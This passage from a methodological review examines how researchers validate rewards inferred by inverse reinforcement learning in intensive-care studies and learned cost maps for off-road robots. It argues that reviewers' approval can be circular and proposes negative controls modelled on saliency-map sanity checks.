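Their apparent goals were very different. The linear reward rises with lactate, although high lactate is a warning sign. It falls as patients become more conscious on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which runs from 3 (deep coma) to 15 (full alertness). It also rises as systolic blood pressure falls, even though the doctors being modelled are trying to raise it. The policy learned with this reward prescribed fluids but not vasopressors, a failure that the overall percentage had hidden.

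Most of the additive curves look much more sensible. The reward for mean blood pressure rises above 65 mmHg and falls above 100. The reward for lactate drops beyond 2, and the reward for temperature is highest between 36 and 38 degrees. The reward for consciousness rises steadily.

Chang and colleagues attribute the linear model's sign reversals to fitting curved relationships by changing the signs of correlated features. Their simulation of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, suggests that this is not the only cause. In one test they defined the true reward as linear, so a linear model had exactly the right form, yet it learned the wrong direction for glucose. Its policy still earned 0.343 on average, compared with 0.345 for the expert policy, so a learned reward can have a reversed sign even when the resulting behaviour is nearly perfect.

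The same simulation shows how clinical intuition can mislead a reviewer. Chang and colleagues warn that their invented rewards may not be clinically meaningful. The linear one scores low blood pressure above normal and gives its largest glucose bonus to the highest level. A clinician should have called this reward absurd, even though it was the one the simulated expert was pursuing.

For the hospital data, the researchers judged the curves themselves and report no clinician reviewer. For mean blood pressure and lactate, they had a reward that clinicians had designed for an earlier study. For most other features, they relied on published normal ranges, many from health websites for the public, including Healthline and WebMD, and one from Wikipedia.

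A clinician should have checked some of these ranges. The paper gives 2.5 to 5.1 as the normal range for potassium, but doctors usually put the lower limit at about 3.5 and regard 2.5 as dangerously low. Its range for blood urea nitrogen, 2.1 to 8.5, matches the normal range in millimoles per litre, but American hospitals normally record milligrams per decilitre, in which healthy values extend to about 20. If the data are in the hospital's usual units, the sharp drop near 8 that Chang and colleagues count as a match lies well inside the healthy range.

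The researchers were also more lenient with the additive reward than with the linear one. The additive reward gives high values to a systolic pressure of around 200, which they attribute to the tree-based method's tendency to stay flat at the edges. It also rewards low blood oxygen, which they consider "likely another artifact". They concede that a heart rate of 20 is probably too low for the high reward it receives. These explanations may be correct, but the researchers treated an odd slope in the linear reward as evidence against that model.

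Their central finding does not depend on the doubtful ranges, because clinicians can reject a reward for coma without a reference table. Inspection revealed a difference between two models that their accuracy did not. Chang and colleagues explain that the program was also trained directly to imitate the clinicians early on, and that without this training the additive model's matching fell from 74.7% to 12.9%. A policy can therefore score well because of the imitation training, whatever its reward.

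Yu and colleagues had already encountered the same problem in their 2019 ventilator study. They took their reward terms from clinicians at a Philadelphia hospital and inferred the seven weights from MIMIC-III. The learned weights ranged from 0.02 to 0.28, yet the resulting policy matched 53.9% of the recorded actions, compared with 53.5% when all seven weights were equal. They call the difference between the weights surprising, but still conclude from the learned set that doctors prioritize stable vital signs and the cost of each extra hour on the ventilator.

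The paper reports no outside review of these weights, though a clinician would have had reason to question them. Taken at face value, an extra hour on the ventilator (weight 0.28) matters 14 times as much as having to put a patient back on it (0.02). The text also describes the hourly term as a cost while the printed formula adds it to the reward, which a reviewer who saw only the seven weights could not have known.

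### Pure oxygen among the best states

Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, used IRL to look for poor decisions in the records of 4,488 patients with hypotension and 6,224 with sepsis. The records came from MIMIC-IV, a later database from the same Boston hospital. For each condition, they grouped the patients' measurements into 200 clusters, which served as states, and inferred a reward for each state. They then removed the half of the treatment histories that departed furthest from the apparent consensus reflected in these rewards, and fitted the rewards again.

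To interpret the result, they averaged the measurements in the 25 states with the highest rewards and the 25 with the lowest. For sepsis, they report that the best states after pruning have averages "closer to expected clinical norms". This is plausible for heart rate, which fell from 90.6 to 86.0 beats per minute, but not for the inspired-oxygen fraction, the share of oxygen in the gas a patient breathes, which is 0.21 in room air. That fraction averaged 0.97 in the best states before pruning and 1.00 afterwards, so patients in those states were apparently breathing pure oxygen.

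Other studies contradict that reading. Chang and colleagues put the normal range at 21% to 50% and cite oxygen toxicity above it. The Philadelphia guideline behind Yu and colleagues' model requires 50% or less before a patient comes off the ventilator. By either standard, pruning moved this measurement in the wrong direction.

Clinicians set the oxygen level themselves, so the high reward for pure oxygen may only reflect what they often give to very sick patients. The data could also be at fault. After pruning, the oxygen fraction in the best states had a standard deviation of 0.00, which looks more like a default or capped value than measurements from a group of real patients. The worst states averaged 0.91 before pruning and 0.94 afterwards, so the best and worst states hardly differ on this measurement. Bovenzi and colleagues do not discuss any of this.

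Averages can also hide problems. In the hypotension model, mean blood pressure was about 69 mmHg in the best states and 76 in the worst after pruning. Taken alone, these averages suggest that lower pressure is better for patients whose pressure is already too low. But the standard deviation among the worst states was about 40, so they probably include both very low and very high pressures. A reviewer would need to see the individual states, or at least the spread, to judge whether the reward had penalised the right ones.

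Bovenzi and colleagues also used their own judgment of what was reasonable before the final fit. They removed extreme values and clusters with fewer than ten members, because the method otherwise tended to focus on "unreasonable states". This cleaning is sensible, but it makes a reasonable-looking result less surprising. Physicians recommended the normal values used to fill gaps at the start of a stay, but the paper doesn't report any physician's opinion of the reward.

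That omission matters because the researchers drew further conclusions from their rewards. In the hypotension data, they found that Black patients would gain more than White patients from treatment that followed the consensus, by 0.0098 on a reward scale from −1 to 1. Disparities in care may well be real, and the paper cites other evidence for them, but this estimate measures benefit using an inferred reward that no outside clinician is known to have checked. Data on patient deaths also provided little support, since the removed histories had no detectable association with dying in hospital.

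### Who judged the rewards, and by what standard

The four studies differ more in their models than in the rigour of their reviews.

| Study | Who judged the reward | What they saw | Criteria set beforehand | What they rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | The researchers; no outside reviewer reported | Seven weights and a ranking of the features behind the policy | None reported | Nothing |
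| Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez | One practising intensivist | A heat map of rewards and the cut-offs for five features | None reported; he used his own clinical thresholds | Some intermediate penalties on creatinine |
| Chang and colleagues | The researchers; no outside reviewer reported | Curves for 29 features | Normal ranges for 15 features, but no stated limit on deviations | The linear reward; they excused oddities in the additive one |
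| Bovenzi and colleagues | The researchers; no outside reviewer reported | Average measurements in the 25 best and 25 worst states | "Clinical norms", without stated limits | Nothing after the final fit |

Only one of the four studies reports a judgement by someone other than the researchers. That judgement came from a single intensivist, and we don't know how far another would have agreed with him. All four studies used records from the same Boston hospital, so rewards that look familiar may reflect the habits of one group of doctors as much as any general goal of intensive care.

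### Studies from 2025 and 2026

These papers are older, but newer ones do not seem to have replaced them. No clinical IRL study from 2025 or 2026 appears to report clinicians judging the inferred reward itself. Researchers have instead tested the resulting policies or the data used to infer the reward.

Perera, Liu and colleagues (2025) took the first approach in *Smart Imitator*, using 19,711 sepsis and 7,234 diabetes histories. They sorted clinical decisions by quality, inferred a reward from the sorted policies, and trained a new policy on it. Estimated sepsis mortality was 19.6% lower than with the best competing method. This is evidence about the policy's likely results, subject to the usual weaknesses of estimates from old records, but it doesn't show clinicians which goals produced those results.

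Clinicians had a larger part in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026). Its method is related to IRL, but learns from comparisons between patients' histories instead of assuming that doctors acted well. A large language model read discharge summaries and scored each patient's course from 1, for a rapid and possibly preventable death, to 5, for a good recovery. The program then learned a reward that gives higher totals to histories with higher scores.

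Three clinicians independently scored 150 of the summaries on the same written scale. Their agreement, measured by a weighted kappa on which 1 is perfect, was 0.910 with the language model and 0.917 with one another. As a negative control, Tan and colleagues shuffled the scores among patients and learned the reward again. The reward learned from the real scores had a correlation of −0.57 with death in hospital, compared with 0.03 for the reward learned from the shuffled scores.

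These checks are much stronger than an informal look at a heat map, but the clinicians checked the scores, not the reward. Tan and colleagues plotted the reward at different doses of fluids and vasopressors. It penalised high doses in patients with mild illness and favoured moderate doses in the sickest, which they describe as clinically plausible. Several of them work at a hospital, so this may be an informed opinion. However, they used a panel, a scale and a measure of agreement to assess the summaries, and they report no separate ones for the reward.

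*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük et al., 2026) addresses a problem that would remain even with an excellent panel. Doctors at the bedside see things that the database lacks. Suppose a quarter of patients have low blood pressure, and doctors give them treatment A and everyone else treatment B, but the records omit blood pressure. Conventional IRL may infer that B is better and that doctors make a mistake a quarter of the time. A reviewer would be right to object to that reward, but could not tell from the reward alone that a missing measurement had caused the problem.

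Their method estimates how much hidden information would make the recorded decisions look optimal. It first fits one reward for all patients, then finds the smallest adjustments for each stay that explain the remaining choices. In the MIMIC-IV hypotension data, the shared reward matched 63.22% of clinicians' actions, and the adjustments raised this to 89.41%. When the researchers hid every measurement except time, the adjustments more than doubled in size, as they should if the method detects missing information.

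The increase in matching is less impressive than it looks, because the model could fit up to 120 numbers for each stay to the same actions it was trying to explain. The method also assumes that the clinicians acted almost optimally, so it attributes their decisions to missing information when the cause might have been error or disagreement between doctors. A reviewer could still use it to find where the shared reward explains the decisions poorly. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez's intensivist had no such guide when he reviewed the creatinine penalties, although the researchers acknowledged that many decisions depended on factors outside their data.

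## What roboticists look for in learned cost maps

Unlike an intensivist reviewing a table of rewards, a roboticist reviewing a cost map can compare it with a photograph of the ground it depicts and test the costs by driving a vehicle over that ground. In *Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain*, Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2010) could do both with the costs they learned for Crusher, an unmanned vehicle that can cross ditches, boulders and dense vegetation. They searched for costs that give the experts' paths a lower total cost than the alternatives, which makes their method a form of IRL, although it does not use the maximum-entropy model.

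### Reading a map against the ground

Silver and colleagues show a satellite image of a 10 km² part of a Crusher test site above two cost maps of the same area, one learned and one hand-made. With the three aligned, an engineer can start by checking terrain whose cost nobody disputes. Trees, water and steep slopes should have a high cost. Trails should have a low cost along their whole length, because a high-cost patch can send the planner off the trail.

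Boundaries are harder to judge. If the cost rises several metres before the tree line, the vehicle loses usable ground, and if it rises too late, the vehicle may hit a trunk. Wulfmeier, Wang and Posner (*Watch This*, 2016) used IRL to learn cost maps from 13 people driving a golf cart on the footpaths and cycle lanes of Milton Keynes in England. All the maps blurred the costs around obstacles. They explain that people mostly drove down the middle of the paths, so training concentrated on what the middle looks like.

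Cells that no demonstration crossed need separate attention, because they may be dangerous or just not on anyone's way. Other cells lie where the sensors could not see, and the software still has to give them a value. Guaman Castro, Triest and colleagues (2022), in *How Does It Feel?*, set these unseen cells to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. They mask them in one version of their figure. Without the mask, a reader could mistake missing data for moderately rough ground.

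Guaman Castro and colleagues describe their inspection unusually plainly. They drove an all-terrain vehicle around their test site by remote control and "visually analyzed the predicted costmaps". Changes in ground texture usually showed up in the map, though the team did not count the exceptions. Grass had higher costs than smooth dirt, and large patches of gravel had higher costs than smooth terrain. The costs were learned from the vehicle's vibration, not through IRL, but an engineer would inspect an IRL map in the same way.

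A map for a single speed can also hide how predicted cost changes with speed. On one 200-metre trail, the average predicted cost rose from 0.093 at 3 metres per second to 0.201 at 7. At 10 metres per second it fell to 0.195, although the measured vibration cost kept rising. Guaman Castro and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of fast driving in the training data. A reviewer who saw only the map for 3 metres per second would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

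Silver and colleagues explain that planners often combine each cell's cost with its neighbours' to allow for the vehicle's width. A low-cost gap one cell wide between two trees may therefore be closed to the vehicle. It helps to show the engineer the map after this step, with a few planned routes drawn on it.

### Crusher's hand-tuned and learned costs

Crusher's engineers originally made overhead maps by sorting satellite imagery into terrain classes and choosing a cost for each class. Silver and colleagues compared such a map with a learned one over an area of about 60 km², using a set of routes from a team member who had not worked directly on the overhead costs. They scored each map by its loss, a measure from 0 to 1 of how much the planned routes differed from that person's. The learned map's average loss was 23% lower.

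They also timed the work on a smaller site of 2 km². The hand-made map took 40 minutes of classification and 20 minutes of tuning, and its loss was 0.56. Drawing example routes for the learned map took 12 minutes, and its loss was 0.43. When the program learned costs for the engineers' terrain classes instead of the full set of features, the loss was 0.52. Better costs for the same classes therefore account for 0.04 of the improvement, and the richer features for the other 0.09. Preparing for a full field test took one to two days by hand and one to two hours with learning. Neither figure includes the time spent turning raw data into features.

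Crusher then drove each of two courses twice, once with each map. With the learned map it travelled slightly farther, but the total cost that its onboard sensors registered was 23% lower on one course and 15% lower on the other. The highest cost at any point fell from 264.5 to 23.6 on the first course and from 517.9 to 100.2 on the second. The onboard system still used hand-tuned costs, so the scoring is unlikely to have favoured the learned map.

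Engineers had spent more than three years on those onboard costs. The project's records list 145 changes to the structure of the cost function and more than 300 to its parameters, and Silver and colleagues estimate that these changes took hundreds of hours. The demonstrations for a learned replacement took a few hours. Crusher made 295 trips between waypoints with the hand-tuned costs and with each of three learned versions. The best learned version had a higher average commanded speed (3.39 metres per second against 3.24) and about the same rate of emergency stops (0.030 per trip against 0.027).

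Another learned version had 0.054 emergency stops per trip, twice as many as the hand-tuned costs. Silver and colleagues had fitted it for a planner that ignores how sharply the vehicle can turn. Such a planner can go around a bush with almost no detour, so a small cost on the bush is enough to explain why the expert avoided it. A real vehicle has to make a wide turn, so the bush needs a higher cost before the turn is worthwhile. A map with this fault could still rank every obstacle above the surrounding grass, and an engineer who checked only the order of the costs would approve it.

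### Four maps that disagree about pits

Even a correct reading of the terrain may not settle which costs are right. In *Off-road Autonomous Vehicles Traversability Analysis and Trajectory Planning*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2019) used maximum-entropy IRL to learn four cost functions, each from 320 laser-scanned scenes. The first came from normal driving on straight, flat roads, and the second from real drives that avoided pits. For the other two, the researchers made up routes for an imagined, stronger vehicle, which crosses pits that block its way in the third set and every pit on the road in the fourth. The maps therefore represent different driving behaviours, which need not come from different drivers.

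All four maps assign high costs to trees and bushes. The second assigns pits a higher cost than flat road, while the third and fourth assign them a lower cost, with the fourth assigning the lowest. Someone responsible for an ordinary car would approve the second map, but someone who knew that the vehicle could cross pits and save time by doing so might accept the fourth. Zhu and colleagues write that their experiments are "not to find the best cost map", and a reviewer could not identify the best map by inspection either without knowing whose preference it should reflect.

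An engineer who knows the preference can make a more specific criticism. A driver who crosses only the pits that block the way should prefer flat road to a pit, and a pit to having no way through. The third map assigns pits a lower cost than flat road, so a vehicle using it could drive into pits that it could easily avoid. Zhu and colleagues do not comment on this.

The first map also sent vehicles through pits when the researchers tested it on new scenes, but it did so because its training roads had no pits, whereas the fourth map did so because its demonstrations crossed them. Predictive accuracy doesn't identify the right map either. Zhu and colleagues compared each map's routes with demonstrations of its own kind, and the routes from the map that favours every pit were closest to their demonstrations, with an average distance of 2.26 compared with 4.20 for the map that avoids pits.

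*OVerSeeC* (2026) takes the preference as a written instruction and does not use IRL. A language model turns the instruction into code that assigns costs to a satellite image. For one site with a river, the instructions were "avoid river" and "river is dry", and three people per instruction sketched the routes they considered best. The planned route for "avoid river" was about 164 pixels from the sketches for that instruction and 893 pixels from the sketches for "river is dry".

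The same paper uses a simple ranking of terrain types to express a preference. Each pixel on a route adds its terrain's rank minus one to the route's score, and lower scores are better. If trail has rank 1, grass 2 and water 3, a route over 100 pixels of trail, 20 of grass and 5 of water scores 0 + 20 + 10 = 30. A roboticist could write such a ranking before seeing a learned map. However, the ranking gives only the order of the terrain types, and the score treats the step from trail to grass as equal to the step from grass to water.

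### How researchers judged maps in 2025 and 2026

In recent papers, researchers usually inspect their own cost maps. Viswanath, Gregory and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation*, trained a network on satellite images, aerial laser scans and 1,130 km of GPS tracks. The method treats a track only as evidence that a vehicle could pass, so it is not inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). The team examined the resulting maps at two Texas sites outside the training data.

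At the first site, they report that the map correctly gave a high cost to the slopes of a levee and the water beside it, although both look like grass from above. At the second, it followed trails and excluded quarries. They also report that the map sets the cost too high where grass meets brush and along the edges of drainage channels. They attribute this to a lack of training examples of unusual but passable ground.

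They chose the levee site because it had slopes and water, and they do not mention setting limits in advance on what would count as a correct cost. Their training rules also built in part of the expected result, as pretraining on a hand-made cost map does. One rule lowers a cell's target score as its slope increases, to about half at 30 degrees, and another lowers it for surfaces that reflect little laser light, such as water. Without the laser-based rules, heavily used routes scored on average only 0.035 higher than rarely used ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. With the full set of training terms, the difference was 0.200. An engineer's approval of the embankment's cost may therefore reflect the slope rule.

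Several of the same researchers had earlier published *Trailblazer* (Viswanath, Sanchez and colleagues, 2025), a method that learns cost maps from demonstrations. They used example pictures to discuss the maps' quality and found, for instance, that coarse elevation data led to "subpar costmaps and slope distortions". They describe their real-world testing as extensive but give no driving figures.

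The 2026 paper compares cost maps using 356 human drives from places outside the training set. For each cost map, a planner proposed four routes, and the researchers kept the one closest to the human's. They measured closeness by the largest gap between the two routes when followed side by side. This gap averaged 91.6 metres for *Trailblazer*, 68.4 for a hand-designed map with weights tuned to each site, and 61.3 for the new method. Example pictures could not have shown that the hand-tuned map would do better than *Trailblazer*. Viswanath and colleagues add that the human routes also reflect habit, so the benchmark measures agreement with practice, not whether a route is the best one.

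In *TravSUITE*, Triest, Shaban and colleagues (2026) trained IRL cost maps on roughly half of about four hours of expert driving and tested them on the rest. They illustrate the results with two test scenes, cropped to the regions they wanted to discuss. In one, they prefer the map that gives a high cost to unseen ground beside a trail, because that ground is "likely vegetation". This is a reasonable guess, but it means they judged the map against something they had not observed.

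*CREStE* (2025) uses inspection to correct a map as well as to judge it. Its developers first fit a reward map to an expert's drives through urban areas. They then plan routes on the map, and an operator marks the poor ones. The second round of training looks for a reward r that makes this difference large:

E_expert[r] − (α E_marked[r] + (1 − α) E_policy[r])

Each E is the average reward along one kind of route: the expert's, those the operator marked, or those the current policy would take. The number α, which is zero in the first round, sets how much the operator's objections count. The operator judges whole routes and does not have to decide what a cell should cost. However, this method can only correct faults that affect the routes the operator sees.

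### Driving tests as a check

The most common field measure is the number of interventions, or times a safety driver has to take over. In *Learning Risk-Aware Costmaps via Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Off-Road Navigation*, the driver could step in only if the vehicle was about to hit an obstacle or had passed a waypoint without coming within four metres of it. Without such rules, a nervous driver could take over unnecessarily and raise the count for a good map.

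| Study | Source of the costs | Course | Interventions in the comparison run | Interventions with learned costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaman Castro and colleagues | Vibration | 400 m, 3,150 m and 950 m | 7, 9 and 11 with an obstacle map | 3, 6 and 7 |
| *Learning Risk-Aware Costmaps* | IRL | 1.6 km | 7 with an obstacle map | 3 or 4, depending on the risk setting |
| Viswanath and colleagues | GPS tracks and laser-based rules | Four routes, about 1.7 km in all | 14 with no long-range map | 2 |
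| Triest and colleagues | IRL | 1.4 km | 1 with a hand-designed formula whose coefficients IRL adjusted | 2, or 1 with a cautious setting |

Viswanath and colleagues compared their system with a robot that had only short-range planning, so the drop from 14 to 2 shows that a long-range map helps, but not whether their map's costs are better than another map's. Their test did give evidence of the fault they had found by inspection. On one route, the robot drove 220 metres where a human drove 195, partly because it went around lightly wooded ground that a person would have crossed.

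Triest and colleagues found that field results can contradict a test on recorded data. At their main site, routes from their standard map had an average distance of 1.39 from the expert's, compared with 1.46 for routes from the hand-designed formula. On the real course, however, the standard map led to two collisions and the formula to one, counts so small that the order could easily reverse on another day.

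A developer can learn more from the individual failures than from the totals. One of the simpler networks gave a low cost to vegetation outside the camera's view, and the vehicle drove towards it and got stuck. Elsewhere on the course, the standard map gave too low a cost to traffic cones. The cones had not appeared in training, so an engineer could have reviewed every map of the training routes without seeing this fault. The cautious setting, which averages the highest costs that the network predicts as possible for each cell, made the vehicle go around the cones.

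Intervention counts do not show which driving behavior an owner would prefer. *Learning Risk-Aware Costmaps* tested three risk settings, which needed four, three and four interventions. On the most cautious setting, the vehicle avoided patches of moderately high grass where possible, and on the boldest it drove through taller grass. Whether a vehicle should flatten tall grass to save time depends on its owner, as with the pits.

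None of these studies recorded a reviewer's verdict on a map before driving with it, so they can't show how often inspection and driving disagree. The nearest example comes from Wulfmeier and colleagues, who compared three networks using recorded routes instead of a field test. Where laser readings were sparse, one network produced a smoother map than the standard network, and they considered this an improvement. They then set a cost limit for each map that rejected every artificial collision route, and counted how many safe, human-driven routes it also rejected. The standard network rejected 47% of the safe routes, and the smoother one rejected all of them. A third network, which kept fine detail alongside the smoothing, rejected 21%.

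### Errors that show up as places

An error in a map appears at a particular spot, whereas a wrong entry in a table of weights can affect every decision a little, and a reader has to work out where. Wulfmeier and colleagues give an example from a hand-made map. When one laser scanner's angle was off by one degree, obstacles appeared on clear ground in front of the vehicle, and the map rejected 97% of safe routes. Anyone comparing that map with a camera image could point to the false obstacles without knowing the formula behind them. A weight table would have looked the same, because the fault was in the measurements.

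Maps can also hide errors that a table would show. *Learning Risk-Aware Costmaps* uses a separate colour scale for each risk setting, so a slope that changes colour between two of the example maps may have the same cost in both.

The choice of scenes is a bigger problem. A few map crops show only a small part of what a network does, whereas a table of seven weights shows the whole reward. Triest and colleagues had tens of thousands of test frames to choose from, and a scene that clearly illustrates a success is not typical. Developers could instead draw scenes at random within each type of terrain and add scenes where the safety driver intervened.

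## Whether the choice of features decides the verdict in advance

Developers choose the scenes that a reviewer sees. Before they fit a reward, they also choose which features it may depend on, and they naturally pick ones they believe matter. They may also fix the signs of some weights, limit others to a range, and discard fits that look odd. A reviewer who approves the result may only be recognising these choices, and might have approved it whatever the demonstrators had done.

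### The circularity argument

An approval is evidence for a reward only if the reviewer would probably have rejected a wrong one. If the designers' choices exclude nearly every reward that a reviewer would reject, the reviewer will approve whatever the program returns, regardless of the demonstrations. The approval is then not evidence that the reward is right, though it may be.

Bayes' rule makes this precise:

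P(right | approved) / P(wrong | approved) = [P(right) / P(wrong)] × [P(approved | right) / P(approved | wrong)]

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. If it is close to 1, approval barely changes the probability that the reward is correct. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer thinks a reward has a 50% chance of being correct, and a reviewer approves correct rewards 90% of the time. The value of the review then depends on how often the reviewer approves incorrect ones.

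| Wrong rewards that the reviewer approves | Belief after approval | Belief after rejection |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 53% | 33% |
| 50% | 64% | 17% |
| 20% | 82% | 11% |

In the first row, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, so approval raises the developer's belief that the reward is right by only three percentage points. A rejection lowers it by 17, because the reviewer rejects wrong rewards twice as often as right ones. Even if reviewers' errors were independent, 19 reviewers in a row would have to approve the reward to raise the belief from 50% to 90%, and reviewers with the same training who look at the same features will often make the same errors.

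Reviewers also tend to be impressed when all the weights have the expected sign. If six signs were independent coin tosses, all six would be right by luck 1 time in 64. But clinical measurements often improve or worsen together, so the signs may not be independent. Suppose one coin toss decides whether the reward favours healthier patients, and each of the six signs has a 95% chance of matching it. All six are then right about 0.5 × 0.95⁶ = 37% of the time, so six correct signs are hardly better evidence than one. Correlated features can also take opposite signs, as the two blood-pressure readings did, but a penalty on large weights discourages this.

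### How expectations enter a reward

Leaving out a feature fixes its weight at zero. Clinicians helped choose the five measurements in the hypotension study, so the intensivist could not have found a large weight on something irrelevant. Chen, Gao and Zhang also used domain knowledge to choose features in *Quantifying Pilot Operational Deviations Based on Flight Data via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which applies maximum-entropy IRL to 3,325 recorded flights between Lhasa and Chengdu to score how well pilots fly the approach to landing. They picked nine flight parameters and divided three of them (vertical speed, rate of turn and acceleration) into three categories each, which gives 27 states. One of these, state 13, combines a stable descent with a steady heading and speed.

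These categories can hide the behaviour that a reviewer cares about. Chen and colleagues introduce their study with two pilots, one who descends steadily at 700 feet per minute and one who swings between 400 and 1,000. Ordinary monitoring raises no alarm for either, though the second flies less well. The study's "stable descent" category covers 400 to 1,000 feet per minute, so both pilots stay within it the whole way down. A reward based on these categories cannot distinguish the two by descent rate, but an instructor who saw a high reward for "stable descent" would probably approve it.

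Developers can also remove results that would look strange. Bovenzi and colleagues dropped small clusters of patients to avoid unreasonable states. Chen and colleagues assumed that pilots correct one thing at a time, so they allowed only 135 of the 729 possible transitions between states. This rule makes every inferred flight look orderly, but the model identified states just as accurately when they estimated the transitions without it (0.912 on a combined measure of precision and recall in both cases). Without the rule, the model allowed 119 transitions that the rule forbids.

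Sign constraints have a more direct effect. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws random weights for simulated drivers but never lets the collision weight be positive, because a driver with a positive weight would seek crashes. This is sensible when researchers are inventing the drivers. If developers put the same limit on a reward fitted to real driving, a reviewer would learn little from a negative collision weight. A weight of exactly zero would be more informative, because the fitted value might have been positive without the limit.

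Priors and starting values are harder to notice in the finished reward. A penalty on large weights pulls those that the data barely constrain towards zero, where few reviewers will object to them. If training stops early, these weights also stay near their starting values, so they will be sensible if the developer chose sensible starting values.

Finally, developers can fit several rewards and keep the one that looks best. If a wrong fit looks sensible one time in five, the chance that at least one of ten independent wrong fits looks sensible is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. A reviewer who sees only the chosen fit cannot know about the other nine. Developers can avoid this by selecting a fit by its performance on held-out behaviour, or by a rule they wrote down before looking at the results.

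### A network that starts from a hand-made map

The clearest case is a follow-up to the golf-cart study in Milton Keynes. In *Incorporating Human Domain Knowledge into Large Scale Cost Function Learning*, Wulfmeier, Rao and Posner (2016) first trained a network to copy a hand-made cost map, then refined the network with IRL. The map was made with two rules. One marked a cell as an obstacle if its laser points covered more than a set range of heights, and the other widened each obstacle to allow for the vehicle's size.

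Copying the hand-made map makes sense because it gives the network a target in every cell. IRL corrects costs mainly where people drove or where the planner considered driving, so a network that starts from random values learns little about the rest of the map, which comes out noisy.

Pretraining also makes the maps look better. Wulfmeier and colleagues report "more visually distinct obstacle boundaries" and fewer false obstacles than without it. However, the network learned to draw those boundaries from the engineers' rules before it saw any demonstrations. The researchers also stopped the IRL stage early, which gave the demonstrations less opportunity to change what the network had copied. A roboticist who approves a sharply drawn wall far from any driven path may mostly be approving the height rule.

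Pretraining improved prediction. The typical distance between predicted and human routes was 0.286 with the hand-made map, 0.218 with IRL alone and 0.182 with pretraining followed by IRL. The engineers' knowledge was therefore useful, at least near the routes people drove. The distances are much weaker evidence about cells far from those routes, where the hand-made map most influences what a reviewer sees.

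### Experts chosen by the expected answer

The choice of demonstrators can also decide the verdict in advance. Chen and colleagues had no independent record of which pilots flew well, so they inferred the reward from the 20% of training flights that spent the largest share of time in state 13, a steady approach. One of the reward's ten features marks that state. The learned reward gives state 13 a value of 5.52 and no other state more than 1.91. Any instructor would agree that a steady approach is best, but the researchers had already used that belief to choose the demonstrators.

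They anticipated this objection and ran three checks. Removing the special feature for state 13 did not change the ranking of the states. When they redefined experts by how smoothly the raw flight data varied, only 6.2% of flights counted as expert under both the old and new definitions, but the two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.91, where 1 means the same order. Widening the expert group from the top 10% of flights to the top 50% changed the ranking only slightly.

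These checks make it unlikely that the special feature or the exact selection rule produced the ranking. They do not rule out the simpler explanation that every pilot spends nearly all the time in state 13. Expert flights averaged 95.4% of their time there and the others 92.6%, so almost any choice of experts would put this state at the top. The remaining nine features still include one each for stable descent, steady heading and steady speed, and only state 13 has all three. A harder test would fit the reward to the least steady flights and check whether the ranking changed.

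The next-highest rewards also follow frequency. After state 13, the two most common states across all flights are an otherwise steady approach with a fast descent (3.8% of the time) and one with a slow descent (3.0%), and these have the second and third highest rewards. The fast descent scores 1.91, while a slight turn during a stable descent scores 1.25. An instructor could reasonably object to this ranking, since Chen and colleagues note that guidance treats descents of more than 1,000 feet per minute as unstable. They explain the ranking by noting that vertical deviations are more common among the experts. That may describe these pilots fairly, but it makes the reward partly a record of what is usual, like the logarithmic reward that only restates how often people take each action.

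### Negative controls

Developers don't have to guess how often a reviewer approves wrong rewards. They can estimate it with negative controls, which are rewards fitted to behaviour whose connection to any goal they have deliberately broken. For a hospital model, the procedure is:

1. Keep the recorded patient states, but shuffle the clinicians' actions among them so that treatment no longer depends on the patient's condition.
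2. Refit the reward with the same features, sign limits, penalties and starting values. If the method needs a model of how patients respond to treatment, keep the one estimated from the real records.
3. Repeat this with many different shuffles, and choose which fits to display by the same rule as for the real reward.
4. Draw the chosen fits in the same format and on the same scale as the real one.
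5. Show them to reviewers who do not know which is which, and record how many they approve.

If reviewers approve most of the controls, the features and constraints are making the rewards look sensible, and approval of the real reward is little evidence for it. A low approval rate is harder to interpret, because shuffling may flatten the reward and any clinician can reject a blank table. In that case the developers also need controls with some structure, such as a reward fitted to records in which they shuffled whole treatment histories between patients, which preserves the treating clinicians' habit of continuing a drug from one hour to the next.

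This kind of test is modelled on work with image classifiers rather than inferred rewards. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly explain a classifier's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested several ways of drawing them. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers. In another, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, though it did no better than chance on new images. A map that explains what a network has learned should change a great deal in both tests.

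Maps from a method called guided backpropagation stayed almost the same when researchers randomised the network's weights. With integrated gradients, another method, the outline of a bird remained visible after they had randomised much of the network, although the signs of the map's values no longer matched those in the original. Maps for a network trained on shuffled labels still traced the shape of a handwritten zero. Adebayo and colleagues point out that an edge detector, which uses neither the network nor its training data, produces similar images.

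A cost map could mislead a roboticist in the same way. Its inputs already contain the outlines of trees, ditches and trails, so even a poorly trained network may produce a recognisable landscape. The reviewer has to check which areas have low cost and which have high cost, because the shapes may come entirely from the inputs and not from the demonstrations.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found a weakness in the random-weights test. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so a map for a random network could reasonably highlight the digit too. They therefore built tasks in which the correct map differs from what an untrained network would highlight. In one, each image combined two pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, correctly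 highlighted the espresso after training.

For rewards, this suggests including demonstrators whose goals differ from what a reviewer expects, such as the imagined drivers who cross every pit. If a method still gives pits a high cost after learning from those drivers, its features or priors are overriding the demonstrations.

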